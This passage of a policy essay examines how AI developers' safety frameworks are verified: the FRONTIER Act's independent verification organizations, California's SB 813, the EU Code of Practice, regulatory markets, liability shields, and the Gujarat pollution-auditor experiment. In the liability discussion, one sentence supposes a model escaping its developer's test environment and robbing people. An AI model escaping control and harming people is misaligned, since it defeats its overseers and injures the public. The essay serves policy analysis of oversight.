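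But the bill requires the rules only to address nine topics, similar to those in SB 53. An Under Secretary could meet this requirement with a list of headings. The text also doesn't state that a developer's framework must meet the minimum requirements, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* does. A court would probably follow the summary, since the rules would otherwise have little purpose, but Congress could easily add the missing words.

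The minimum rules matter most for developers that are large but not very large. They would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day of a continuing violation would count separately. A developer that promised continuous monitoring and stopped for six months could owe about $180 million, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois. Penalties that large give developers as strong a reason to make fewer promises as to keep the ones they make. No IVO would assess what a developer left out of its framework, so a weak federal minimum could make these frameworks worse.

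### Whether benefits outweigh the risk

The IVO judges whether a very large developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

Suppose a model is expected to bring $40 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $20 billion, so the model passes the bill's test. Suppose also that a $100 million safeguard would halve the chance of disaster. It would prevent $10 billion of expected harm, a hundred times its cost. But the bill wouldn't require it, because the model's expected benefits already exceed its expected harm. In a negligence suit, a court would probably find the developer careless for leaving it out.

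The bill's test would catch models expected to do more harm than good overall, but it doesn't require a developer to take every precaution worth its cost. A better test would also check whether the developer had left out any safeguard that would prevent much more harm than it cost.

The bill also doesn't specify which benefits count. If an assessor counts only what a new model adds over the one it replaces, the benefits could be small and the test quite strict. If the assessor counts everything that people will do with the new model, almost any popular product might pass. The bill also doesn't require an assessor to consider whether the people who bear the risk, including those who could be killed in an attack, are the ones who get the benefits.

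### What happens after a bad assessment

An IVO would report at least every six months to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. If it recommended changes, the developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would have to publish a redacted copy of the assessment. If the IVO later decided that an earlier finding of adequacy no longer held, it would have to issue a further report within seven days.

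Suppose an IVO tells the one-hour developer that its tests are inadequate and recommends tasks lasting several days. The developer replies that it will consider longer tasks next year. The IVO calls this response inadequate, and the developer publishes everything on time. The developer has apparently done nothing that the bill would penalize. The bill's fines cover failures to hire an IVO, provide access, respond or publish, but it doesn't list ignoring the IVO's advice as a violation. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. Those rules might solve the problem, but the bill doesn't specify a fine for breaking them.

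An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A first order would last up to 45 days, and a final order 90 days unless the Secretary renewed it. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $10 million a day. Many inadequate frameworks wouldn't justify a suspension order, because a developer's poor tests may miss a danger that no one can show is imminent.

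The bill gives developers no liability protection, but it makes IVOs immune from suits over catastrophes caused by models they assessed, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. A developer that followed its framework, passed its audit and satisfied its IVO could still be sued for negligence, because the bill preserves state laws that apply generally and don't target AI developers.

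This makes the weak consequences of a bad assessment less worrying. After an accident, the electricity company could show the court that an expert had told the developer to use longer tests and that the developer had refused. That would be strong evidence of negligence and perhaps of recklessness. If Congress later added a safe harbor for developers that followed their own frameworks, they would have much less legal pressure to act on such advice.

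### Support and objections

King supports the bill mainly because it leaves technical standards to specialists, who can change their methods as AI changes. He also likes that it reserves the most expensive review for the companies likely to pose the greatest risk. Charlie Bullock, who had called SB 3444 a contender for the worst state AI bill ever, called this one "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to King.

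Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, was more critical. In the group's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, he objected that developers would do their own cost-benefit analysis and decide first whether to release a dangerous model, although they have a strong incentive to release it. He credited the bill for letting the government halt a release.

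Carson is right about the first decision. A developer wouldn't need an IVO's approval to release a model and could release one between assessments. The IVO would review the company's general approach and could challenge its conclusions. But if a model helps people build weapons, a correct assessment a few months after release may come too late, especially if the developer has published the model's weights, because it can't take them back.

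Requiring approval before release would address this objection, but it would delay useful models, and the approver would need to know how to tell whether a model is safe. Congress could limit the delay by requiring approval only for models that reach a dangerous capability threshold. But a developer that chose the threshold and ran the tests would have a reason to find that its model fell just below the threshold.

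Carson's objection about timing seems easier to fix. The bill would immediately preempt state rules on transparency, audits and incident reports, while existing large developers would have up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and hire an auditor. Existing very large developers would have to hire an IVO within a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first one with room for clients. The sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the kinds of laws they mean to preempt. So there might be up to a year when neither California nor the federal government could enforce a developer's framework. Congress could avoid this by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

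Carson's group also notes that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The discussion draft had a section protecting them from retaliation. An auditor reviews a company for part of the year and relies mostly on the company's own records, so employees may be the only people who know that a team filled in its test log without running the tests.

Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on September 17 that none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

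### The European Code of Practice

The EU regulates both the content of frameworks and the safety of models. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, the Act's term for large-scale harms from such models. The Code of Practice describes how developers can do this and specifies some of what a framework must contain.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) shows how detailed these requirements can become. It interprets the rules and adds a checklist. A framework must describe who oversees risks, who owns them, who supports and monitors the people managing them, and who provides assurance that the system works. The developer must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. SaferAI's scores showed the most room for improvement in governance,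 so it makes sense to be specific here.

These requirements concern who manages risk, not how much risk is acceptable. A developer could fill all four roles with excellent people and still run one-hour tests. The regulator would have a better argument against such tests under the Code's call for state-of-the-art evaluations.

Signing the Code gives a developer a recognized way to show that it complies with the AI Act. A developer that doesn't sign has to show compliance in another way. The Commission also has to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets fines. But signing is not a safe harbor of the kind in SB 3444, because the Commission can still act if a signatory's precautions fall short, and victims keep whatever claims they have under national law.

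The EU's AI Office, which is part of the Commission, can review frameworks in more detail than the public, who may see only a summary. Since August 2, 2026, it has also had the power to enforce the rules. The Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company with €30 billion in revenue could be fined up to €900 million. The risk of such a fine could make a developer take more precautions, because a weak framework can be evidence that the company hasn't done enough to reduce risk.

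There is little evidence so far of how the Office will judge adequacy. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Those requests don't show what the Office would reject.

The Office may also struggle to keep up. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face intrusion from a company's blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). According to the same article, the Office now has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. This should help, but the Office would still need enough experts to follow up on what they report.

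The table compares how each approach would treat a developer that follows a weak framework.

| Law or bill | Who checks that the developer follows its framework | Who judges whether the framework is adequate | Likely result for a weak framework that the developer follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | An independent auditor | Nobody, unless someone sues | A clean audit |
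| FRONTIER Act, large developers (not enacted) | An independent auditor | Nobody, beyond any federal minimum rules | A clean audit if the framework meets the minimum |
| FRONTIER Act, very large developers (not enacted) | An independent auditor and an IVO | An IVO | A critical report; suspension only if catastrophe is imminent |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice (enforceable since August 2026) | The AI Office | The AI Office | Possible corrective measures or fines |

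### Whether anyone can judge adequacy yet

An assessor can already find some serious faults in a framework without an exact estimate of the chance of disaster. It could run the developer's hacking tests on a model known to be capable of long attacks, and see whether the tests detect the danger. It could hire specialists to attack the developer's safeguards for two weeks. It could also compare the framework with other developers' frameworks, and ask why one company tests for an hour when the rest test for several days.

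Checking that a framework is adequate is much harder than checking that it is followed. OpenAI has acknowledged that it lacks a robust test for long-range autonomy, and Anthropic's long laboratory trial on biological risk produced ambiguous results. If the developers can't settle these questions, an outside assessor with less time and less access probably can't either. The FRONTIER Act's test would be especially difficult to apply. In the earlier example, the model fails if the chance of a $2 trillion disaster is above 2%. One competent assessor might estimate 0.5% and another 5%, and nobody has a record of past disasters to check either estimate against.

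Government researchers could improve the tests that assessors use. King wants Congress to invest heavily in the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already develops evaluation methods. The discussion draft would have authorized $100 million a year for the center through fiscal year 2029, but the FRONTIER Act leaves out this funding.

For now, assessors are probably better at rejecting bad frameworks than at certifying good ones. A legislature could reasonably use their findings to order corrections or deny a developer legal protection. It would have much less reason to grant immunity when an assessor finds no serious fault, because there may be one that nobody yet knows how to look for.

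## Who chooses, pays and licenses the verifier

A government can have an outside verifier judge an AI developer's safety framework, instead of leaving that to the developer. But a developer that chooses and pays its verifier may still get the answer it wants by picking one with weaker standards. Suppose one verifier insists on testing models' hacking ability with tasks that take several days, while a competitor accepts one-hour tasks and charges half as much. A developer in a hurry will hire the competitor, and the strict verifier will lose clients until it relaxes its requirements. TRUSTe had a similar incentive to be lenient, because it depended on fees from the websites it certified.

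Several AI policy proposals would deal with this by having the government license verifiers and threaten to revoke their licenses. An experiment with pollution auditors in India suggests that licensing alone may not be enough.

### Regulatory markets

Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an early version of this idea in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Their fuller account, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), starts from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI and keep them current. Industry standards bodies have more expertise, but voters can't hold them accountable for deciding how much risk society should accept.

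In a regulatory market, the government decides what outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators to achieve it. Companies must buy services from one of these regulators, but can choose which one and can switch. The regulators compete on cost and efficiency, which gives them a reason to invest in better ways of monitoring AI.

Each private regulator has to show that its methods achieve the outcome the government sets or lose its license, which is meant to keep regulators from competing on leniency. For self-driving cars, a government could set a maximum accident rate and compare the crash records of each regulator's clients. If a regulator let its clients skimp on safety, their records would be worse. Its competitors would also have a reason to expose it, and the government would have to watch perhaps five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

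This answer to the race to the bottom is convincing for car crashes, which happen often enough to count, but much less so for catastrophes. Hadfield and Clark discuss companies that would test whether a model could help terrorists make biological weapons. There is no accident rate to measure, so a group of experts would license the testers if their methods justified "high confidence" that the model was safe from such misuse. The experts would decide what that phrase meant, and might develop more precise measures over time. That may be the best a government can do, but officials who can't tell whether a developer's tests are good enough will also struggle to judge a verifier's.

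Hadfield and Clark accept that the model depends on governments being willing to pay for oversight and use it. They give two warnings. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies had no formal government oversight, and the law shielded them from liability for mistaken ratings. Before the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the US aviation regulator relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own systems, and its oversight was badly underfunded. (The FRONTIER Act's licensed IVOs would have a similar shield.)

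### Trading liability for oversight

Dean Ball, a policy researcher and fellow at Fathom, adapted Hadfield and Clark's model in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Their model would require companies to have a private regulator, but Ball would make this optional and offer protection from lawsuits to attract developers.

A government commission would license private bodies with technical expertise and independence from the industry. Each body would publish its own safety and security standards, certify developers that met them, and audit those developers once a year. A certified developer would be immune from tort claims over harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if it broke the standards and the private body withdrew its certificate.

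Ball compares AI to electricity and the telephone. If a criminal uses a phone to defraud thousands of people, the victims can't sue the phone company. Ball argues that intelligence has so many uses that almost any misuse is foreseeable, so a developer could face claims over nearly anything its customers did. Judges and juries with no expertise in AI would then set the first real safety standards, case by case, after accidents had happened.

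The comparison with a phone company works fairly well for ordinary fraud but less well for biological weapons, because a phone company can do little to stop a caller from planning an attack, while an AI developer can train its model to refuse and watch for suspicious requests. Ball lists both kinds of safeguard among the tasks for which only the developer could take primary responsibility.

The protection is narrower than SB 3444's because it excludes grossly negligent developers and covers only misuse by others. If a model escaped from the developer's own test environment and robbed people, the victims could still sue the developer. The power station accident is harder to classify. The model was working for a customer, but the electricity company could argue that nobody had misused it.

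Ball also suggests weaker versions. The full protection could apply only below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage. Above it, the developer could get either a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care or no protection. SB 3444 did the opposite, protecting developers only when the damage was very large.

### When a verifier loses its license

Ball would counter the race to the bottom by penalizing a verifier's clients along with the verifier. If the commission revoked a verifier's license for negligence, every developer it had certified would lose protection. A careful developer would therefore avoid a verifier known to be lenient, since a disaster at another client could end its own protection too.

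How well this works depends on how likely the commission is to act and how long the developer would go without protection. In the earlier economic example, meeting a standard of 0.5 cost the developer $25 million. A lenient verifier that accepted 0.2 would cut this to $4 million, saving $21 million. If losing the license exposed the developer to one year of ordinary liability, it would expect to pay another $32 million in damages. The lenient verifier would still be cheaper unless the chance of losing the license was above about 66%. If the developer went three years without protection, that threshold would fall to about 22%.

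A developer that could quickly get a certificate from another verifier would have even less to fear. The threat would also be weak if the developer kept its protection for harm that had already happened, because the commission would probably discover the verifier's negligence only after a disaster.

The small number of frontier developers also makes revoking a verifier's license risky. If one verifier had certified three of the five largest, revocation would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. Ball calls revocation a "blunt instrument" and wants the commission to use it only for serious misconduct. That is sensible, but a verifier could then be somewhat too lenient for years without losing its license.

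Ball suggests keeping verifiers independent by making their staff sell shares in AI companies, barring people who recently worked in the industry from their boards, and limiting the proportion of staff with an industry background. These rules would reduce personal conflicts of interest, but verifiers would still need clients.

### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California considered a broader bargain in SB 813, introduced by State Senator Jerry McNerney. According to his office, the safety standards would be voluntary, but developers who met them and obtained a certificate would be eligible for legal protections. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, considered itself one of the few organizations qualified to become a verifier, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

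Under the March 2025 version, the attorney general would have designated private verifiers based on plans they submitted. A company sued for personal injury or property damage would have had an affirmative defense if the AI system was certified by a verifier at the time of the injury. The defense would have covered both the system's developer and businesses that used it, and only intentional misconduct would have defeated it. A reckless developer could therefore have escaped liability, which even SB 3444 would not have allowed.

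The checks on verifiers were weak. The attorney general had to designate at least one verifier, could not modify its plan, and would rely on it to audit its own independence. The attorney general could revoke a designation if a certified system caused significant harm, but the developer would apparently keep its defense, which depended on whether the system was certified at the time of the injury.

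The California Senate Judiciary Committee warned that the bill could create a "race to the bottom" because verifiers competing for business would have a reason to lower their standards. It also expected certified developers to do only enough to keep their certificates. A business that bought a certified system would be better off not investigating the system's dangers, because knowing about them might help a victim prove intent. In the analysis's example, a company notices serious safety problems in its self-driving cars and puts them on the road anyway. If a car killed a pedestrian, the family could sue neither the company nor the developer.

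The Consumer Attorneys of California, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, made a simpler objection. It argued that a developer could already use compliance with a verifier's good standards to persuade a court that it had been careful, and that victims shouldn't lose their claims because a developer had met poor ones. This seems largely right, although relying on courts leaves developers with the uncertainty that they want a safe harbor to remove.

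McNerney agreed to replace the affirmative defense with a rebuttable presumption of due care, available only to developers. The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) described this version in May 2025. By January 2026 the protection seems to have been removed entirely, since the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) lists no such protection among the bill's provisions. TechNet now complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives".

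The Legislature kept changing the bill. In a July version, a new state commission would have written both minimum standards and more demanding ones, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). The final law contains neither the commission nor the two sets of standards. It passed the Assembly 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the governor signed it on September 9, 2026.

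*SB 813* (GovBuddy, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to write criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending them. An IVO can charge the company it assesses reasonable market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. It must reach its conclusions free of the company's control. The law doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO.

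In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Courts already treat industry custom similarly.

The amendments removed the risk that lenient certification would give developers a safe harbor, but they also removed most of the reason to seek a certificate. Some developers may still want one to reassure customers. California also dropped a requirement, in an earlier version of SB 53, that large developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Illinois now requires.

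### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when companies neither choose nor pay their auditors. They worked with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with high pollution potential to hire private auditors, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and reported to the regulator.

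The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could remove auditors that filed inaccurate reports. An audit firm could work for the same factory for no more than three years in a row. These safeguards were sensible, but the factories chose and paid the auditors. They paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, would have cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported, and the regulator considered the reports too unreliable to use.

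The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly put about half of them under a new system with four changes:

- The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each factory, which had to accept it.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings. These visits are called back-checks.
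- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the back-checks earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without warning the auditors. In those factories, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed the factory meeting a pollution limit. Many of the reported figures were just under the limit, where they were unlikely to attract attention.

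Under the new system, the share of false reports fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by an average of 0.30 standard deviations. Auditors under the new system reported readings 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher, closing at least half of the gap.

Average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the factories under the new system about six months after the last audits. The reduction came mostly from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear from honest reports because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for factories far above the limits.

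Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one. This is good evidence that the incentives changed auditors' behavior, and that the new system hadn't simply attracted more honest firms.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. They argue that the changes reinforced each other, because a factory could have bribed its assigned auditor if there had been no back-checks, and auditors would still have gained business from a reputation for leniency if they hadn't been assigned at random. A separate, nonexperimental comparison suggests that the accuracy bonuses in the second year helped. The researchers also caution that other industries and countries may respond differently.

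### What would work for AI

Gujarat already certified auditors and could revoke their certification, but their audits were still unreliable. Ball's proposal adds a stronger punishment, which also falls on the verifier's clients. But developers would still choose their verifiers, and presumably pay them, which is the arrangement that caused the trouble in Gujarat.

Banning payments that depend on the result, as SB 813 does, prevents only the crudest kind of influence. A verifier on a flat fee still knows that it could lose next year's contract if its report is harsh. The factories in the experiment couldn't use that threat because they had no say in who audited them. None of the AI proposals described here would have an outsider assign verifiers. Hadfield and Clark, like Ball, want companies to be able to switch verifiers so that verifiers have a reason to improve their methods, but the risk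 of losing clients also gives verifiers a reason to please those clients.

Paying verifiers from a common fund has more support. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework, which recommends government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend financially on any one developer. The framework also recommends publishing standards for evaluators and exploring a licensing system.

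Back-checks would be harder to copy. A factory's wastewater has a measurable level of pollution, and a second team can test it a few days later. A government could check the factual parts of an AI assessment in a similar way, for example by rerunning some of the developer's hacking tests or asking a second verifier to examine the same model without seeing the original report. That would catch a verifier that signed off on tests nobody had run. But nobody could check an estimate of the chance of disaster this way. If the government rewarded verifiers for agreeing with each other, they might all give the conventional answer.

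The market for AI verifiers would also be far smaller. In the first year of the experiment, 42 audit firms worked in the sample. An audit team with the maximum load of 15 factories a year would lose only about 7% of its work if one client left, while a verifier with two frontier developers as clients would lose half. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies are too few to support a competitive market of private regulators.

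Random assignment could still stop a developer from picking the most lenient verifier. But a new verifier might need months to understand the developer's systems, and every change of verifier would give more people access to the developer's secrets. With so few companies, it may be more practical to pay verifiers from a common fund, appoint them for several years, and let a developer dismiss one only with a regulator's approval. The verifier would then have much less to lose by writing a critical report.

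Honest reports also need to have consequences. Gujarat's regulator could fine or close a factory, so factories had a reason to pollute less once the regulator could trust the readings. An accurate assessment of an AI developer's framework would do less good if the developer could publish it without having to change anything.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine developers' models. A developer could pay its evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours.

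The draft has the same payment rule as SB 813 but weaker controls on who can be an evaluator. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that evaluators could certify themselves and that the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point." With no license to lose, they would have little reason to risk losing a client by being strict.

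A critical report might also have little effect. The department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. Developers could reasonably want a judge to review an order that might cost them billions, but a judge who gave an evaluator's findings no special weight would have to settle difficult technical questions alone.

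Anthropic's June framework had been more demanding about evaluators. After the criticism, the company said it would revise the draft's wording on preemption and suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other problems.

### Evaluators that developers have invited in

Some developers have given outsiders more access than any American law requires. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that six METR staff had access similar to employees' and compared them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It gives its other evaluators less access and less freedom to publish.

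METR's access is comparable to a bank examiner's, but Anthropic invited METR and could presumably end the arrangement, which a bank can't do with its examiners. METR still has some leverage, because it has a reputation to protect and might resign publicly if Anthropic interfered.

OpenAI made agreements in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay in publication. A delay could matter a good deal if it lasted past a model's release. Four assessors should make a problem harder to hide, but only where their scopes overlap.

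Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters (*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, December 2026). The deadline implements the White House accord of September 2026, a set of voluntary commitments. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline, so the companies may choose their auditors before they know what those standards require.

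The table compares these arrangements by who chooses the verifier, who oversees it, and what influence the company keeps.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the verifier | Who oversees the verifier | Company's influence over the verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, old system | The factory | The regulator, which could remove its certification | Chose and paid the auditor; could hire a more lenient one |
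| Gujarat, experiment | The researchers, at random | Independent colleges, through back-checks | Could not choose, pay or dismiss the auditor |
| Regulatory markets | The company, from a licensed group | The government, by measuring outcomes | Can switch to another licensed regulator |
| Ball's proposal | The developer, if it opts in | A government commission | Can switch or leave the scheme |
| California SB 813 (criteria due by 2028) | The developer, if it wants one | A state agency, which can suspend the designation | Can pay, but not according to results; can hire another |
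| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer | Nobody licenses it; evaluators certify themselves | Can pay, but not according to results; can hire another |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | No government license | Narrow redactions; no veto over reports |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | OpenAI | No government license | Agrees the scope; can redact and request delays |
| White House accord | The company | No licensing system announced so far | Hires the auditor |
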